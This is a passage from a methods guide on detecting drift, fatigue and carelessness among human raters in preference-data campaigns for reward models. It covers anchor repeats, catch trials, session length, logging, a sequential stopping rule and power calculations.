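Random queries also help reveal drift, as long as the team spreads them over the whole campaign and always draws them from the same pool. If the pool gains better responses from newer models, a change in the raters' answers may come from those responses rather than the raters.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers in random order, with "annoying" as one possible label. One annotator labelled two batches on different days, and their rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Eighty hidden repeats per annotator had given no clear sign of drift. Because the order was random, a change like this affects all kinds of passage about equally, so comparisons between them are safer than the overall rate.

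The better the selection rule, the more information is lost by choosing some queries at random. If a selected query provides twice as much information as a random one, choosing a tenth of the queries at random reduces the total information by 5%.

### Anchor items of equal difficulty

An anchor item is a query that the team repeats at planned times. What the team can learn from a repeat depends on the time between the two answers. For example, a rater might at first pick the response with citations 88% of the time. That rate could then fall to 62% if she tires, or to 12% if her preference reverses.

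| Rater at the end | Agreement with her answer a few days before | Agreement with her answer in the first week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 79% | 79% |
| Tired | 53% | 59% |
| Opposite taste | 79% | 21% |

Repeats a few days apart would miss the reversal, so the team needs both kinds, with enough other queries in between that she doesn't answer from memory. Swapping the order of the two responses on the repeat also keeps a habit of picking the first one from looking like a stable preference.

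Anchors need to be equally difficult across periods, because raters can reverse their choices on near-ties even when their preferences haven't drifted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences flipped more often than strong ones. With β at 1, a steady rater agrees with herself on 91% of pairs whose scores differ by 3, and on 53% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.5. If the share of anchors with the larger gap falls from 84% to 58% and the rest have the smaller gap, her overall agreement falls from 85% to 75% although she hasn't changed. This can easily happen when the team repeats recent queries after the selection rule has shifted to close pairs.

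The team should use a pilot to choose the anchors before the campaign, then divide them into sets of similar difficulty. Pairs with 85 to 90% agreement are the most sensitive to a change in β. Giving every rater the same anchors also helps, because the team can then compare raters on identical questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) did this with 20 scenarios drawn at random from 1,800.

The direction of the changes matters too. If 37 of 250 repeats change, and at least 25 of those move towards, say, the shorter response, chance is an unlikely explanation. A few changes are only weak evidence, though. The annotator whose "annoying" rate nearly doubled changed two repeats into "annoying" and none out of it, but two changes go in the same direction half the time by chance.

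### Catch trials

A catch trial is a query with an obvious right answer, such as a choice between a coherent response and a nonsensical one. Catch trials measure how often a rater lapses, because even a rater with unusual tastes should get them right. Jones points out that a rater who lapses when choosing between two responses will still pick the right one half the time by chance, so the lapse rate is about twice the error rate. A rater who gets two of 20 catch trials wrong has an estimated lapse rate of roughly 20%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points.

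One catch trial at the beginning is not enough, because it cannot show whether raters' attention fades later. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used one such check when they asked people to rate pairs of chatbot responses, and it excluded 9% of those who read the responses as text. Jones placed about 55 catch trials among 225 test trials, which is thorough but takes up a fifth of the session.

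Even regular checks miss some changes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) re-examined data from 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small images, with ten attention checks mixed in. The accuracy of 18 workers, under 1% of the total, fell by more than ten points between the first and second half, and nine of those 18 had passed the checks. One passed nine of the ten checks although their accuracy dropped to about 15% for a stretch in the middle. Some of these drops may be chance, since a steady worker who is right 85% of the time would show a drop of more than ten points about 2% of the time.

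A rater can also pass an attention check by giving the query to a chatbot. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check that two language models passed.

### The order of queries and the length of sessions

Every session should mix easy and hard queries, so that the close pairs don't all come up when the rater is tired. An adaptive rule will not do this by itself, but the team can reserve a fifth of each batch for wide pairs that the rule treats as settled. If each of those pairs provides a tenth as much information as each of the others, the batch provides 18% less information than it would without them.

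Each rater should also see the batch in a different random order. Otherwise everyone reaches the same queries at the same stage of fatigue, and averaging over raters doesn't remove the effect. Kaufmann and colleagues describe contrast effects, in which a response seems worse because the one before it was excellent. Random order also keeps these from always falling on the same pairs. The team should alternate which response comes first, since Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated the second one about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

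Nobody has established how long a preference-rating session can safely last. Broukhim and colleagues consider sessions of up to an hour viable, because people got faster while their average ratings stayed level. But those who read text judged only 20 pairs in about 26 minutes, and a rater's average can stay level even if they start answering at random. Other work gives reason for caution. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) kept most sessions under about ten minutes for simple image comparisons.

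A session limit of 45 minutes with optional breaks, about what Jones used, is a reasonable start. At the 79 seconds per text pair that Broukhim and colleagues measured, a session holds 34 queries, and 500 queries take 15 sessions. The main drawback is a longer campaign, which gives raters more time to change between sessions.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, because their annotators agreed most when they worked at the same time. A short window makes the answers easier to compare, but higher agreement does not prove that the answers are better, because people who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes.

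### What to record

For each answer, the team should store the rater, the time, the position in the session, the order of the two responses and the response time. It should also store which rule chose the query and the probability that the rule would choose it, which the team needs to correct for the selection later. Storage costs almost nothing, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets usually don't record even breaks, workload or what the rater had seen before.

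Response times need careful interpretation, because Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement. More detailed logs need the same care. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how much of each response people read and found that reading less was not associated with more disagreement.

Copying or pasting large amounts of text is a more useful sign. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), it was a highly effective signal that a survey respondent was using a language model. The paper found less conclusive evidence that asking respondents not to use one worked. It adds that logging copying and pasting raises privacy concerns, so raters should know about the logging.

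### A rule for resting a rater

The team should decide in advance when to rest or stop a rater, or it may be tempted to remove those whose answers it dislikes. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three checks into every bundle of 30 posts and excluded a participant's answers for that bundle after two failures. Such a rule is weak when the catch trials have only two options, because someone who clicks at random passes half the time.

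A sequential probability ratio test combines the results of successive catch trials. Carr, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping in Experimentation With Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, used it to end brain scans early, and saved up to a third of a 12-minute scan. For raters, it works as follows:

1. Describe a careful and a careless rater. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, put the lapse rate of trained adults at about 5%, so a careful rater gets 2.5% of catch trials wrong. Suppose a careless one lapses on 40% of queries and gets 20% wrong.
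2. Start a score at zero. A wrong answer adds ln(0.20/0.025), or 2.08. A right answer adds ln(0.80/0.975), or −0.20.
3. Set the limits. To flag at most about 5% of careful raters and miss about 10% of careless ones, the upper limit is ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, and the lower one is ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.
4. Rest the rater if the score reaches the upper limit, and reset it to zero if it reaches the lower one.

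A rater rests after making two errors with no more than six right answers in the same run, and is cleared after 12 right answers in a row. Carr and colleagues also set a maximum number of observations. The equivalent here is to review the rater's record by hand if neither limit has been reached after 20 catch trials.

A careless rater needs about 12 catch trials on average to reach one of the limits. With one catch trial in every 25 queries, that takes 300 queries, more than half the rater's share. At the rate Jones used, it takes about 60. A team that expects careless raters should include more catch trials. After a rest, the rater can take a short set of new catch trials, and the team should drop the rater only if the errors continue.

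### What the budget can detect

The 1,000 repeats provide 250 for each quarter of the campaign. Suppose agreement on anchors starts at 85%, and the team wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 75%. For pairs of equal difficulty, that is the fall a 27% drop in β would cause. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of repeats needed in each quarter is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.85 − 0.75)²

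Here 0.80 is the average of the two agreement rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and 0.84 sets the power. The numerator is 1.58², or 2.50, and dividing by 0.01 gives 250. The budget is therefore just large enough if the repeats are independent and all have the same interval. Splitting them between short and long intervals halves the number of repeats for each comparison.

But they are not independent, because each rater supplies 12 or 13 of the 250. If one rater has a bad month, several of her repeats go wrong together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula for this, the design effect,

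1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of repeats by the design effect gives the number of independent repeats they are worth. With m at 12.5, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Independent repeats | Chance of noticing the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 250 | 80% |
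| 0.05 | 1.58 | 159 | 61% |
| 0.10 | 2.15 | 116 | 48% |
| 0.20 | 3.30 | 76 | 34% |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured this correlation in preference rating. The table is also somewhat pessimistic for a team that compares each rater with herself, because lasting differences between raters then cancel out, leaving only the differences in how much raters change.

Spreading the same repeats over 40 raters would raise the chance from 48% to 62% when ρ is 0.10, but the team would have to train twice as many people. Under any version of this budget, the team cannot judge one rater by her anchors alone, because a fall in her self-agreement from 85% to 75% means only that she contradicts herself on about three repeats per quarter instead of two.

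Teams can put more effort into labelling where mistakes would do more harm. *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (2025) describes a three-month project in which each of 35,136 sentence pairs was tagged by one person. Twice a week, several taggers also labelled the same 60 to 150 pairs, and experienced attorneys examined the discrepancies and advised individual taggers. Together, the 21 monitoring sets contained 4 to 9% as many pairs as the main dataset, but each pair needed several labels instead of one.

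### From symptom to cause

Each symptom has more than one possible cause, so the team needs a second test before it acts.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on anchors falls | Fatigue, changed preferences, or harder anchors | Compare anchors of equal difficulty, then short and long intervals |
| Good fit on selected queries, poor fit on random ones | A reward model of the wrong form, or a rater who changed while the mix of queries changed | See whether the errors belong to one kind of response or one period |
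| Answers get faster | Practice, skimming, shorter responses, or use of a chatbot | Compare time per word, catch trials and copying before and after |
| Estimated β falls | Fatigue, a moving criterion, or overestimated gaps between close pairs | Re-estimate β by date from random queries, with a criterion that can move |
| Estimated β rises | Practice, answers from memory, or use of a chatbot | Ask new pairs that match the anchors in difficulty |

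If the random queries show the same fall in β as the selected ones, the selection rule is probably not the cause. The team can then fit one of the time-varying models.

### Errors that pass every check

A rater can misread the guidelines and still pass the quality checks. Suppose the guidelines ask for the more helpful response, and she takes this to mean the more detailed one. She picks the same longer response when an anchor question is repeated days later, works at a normal speed, and passes the catch trials because she can still recognize a nonsensical response. A reward model trained only on her answers will also predict her answers to randomly chosen questions well. *RobotEQ 3.0* weights each participant by consistency, and a similar method would give her answers extra weight.

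To find a rater who has misread the criterion, the team has to compare her answers with something other than her own record. Catch trials can separate the intended criterion from a likely misreading, for instance by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. Written reasons also help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked for them on 28% of judgments. The team can also answer some queries itself, but disagreement with the team does not prove that she misread the criterion. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which researchers and paid raters agreed on 46% of summary comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of a small set of tasks.

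If every rater misreads the same sentence in the guidelines, comparing raters with one another won't reveal the mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise a similar concern about strain. In one of their invented examples, a fifth of the answers come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. This shifts the overall preference by 3 points, however many answers the team collects. They have no direct evidence that this happens in preference rating. A team could test for it by giving the same anchors to a second group of raters with a different employer and schedule.

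### When to select at random instead

Random selection is better when the answers must serve purposes the team can't foresee, such as training a different reward model next year or comparing this year's raters with last year's. It is also better when the team can't retrain between batches or set aside queries for repeats and catch trials, because a change in the rater then at least affects all kinds of query about equally.

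The same applies when the expected saving is small, because even a slight fall in β on the harder queries would cancel it. A team that doesn't know how its raters respond to harder queries can start with random selection for all of them, then move half to adaptive selection and compare the two groups on the same anchors and random queries.
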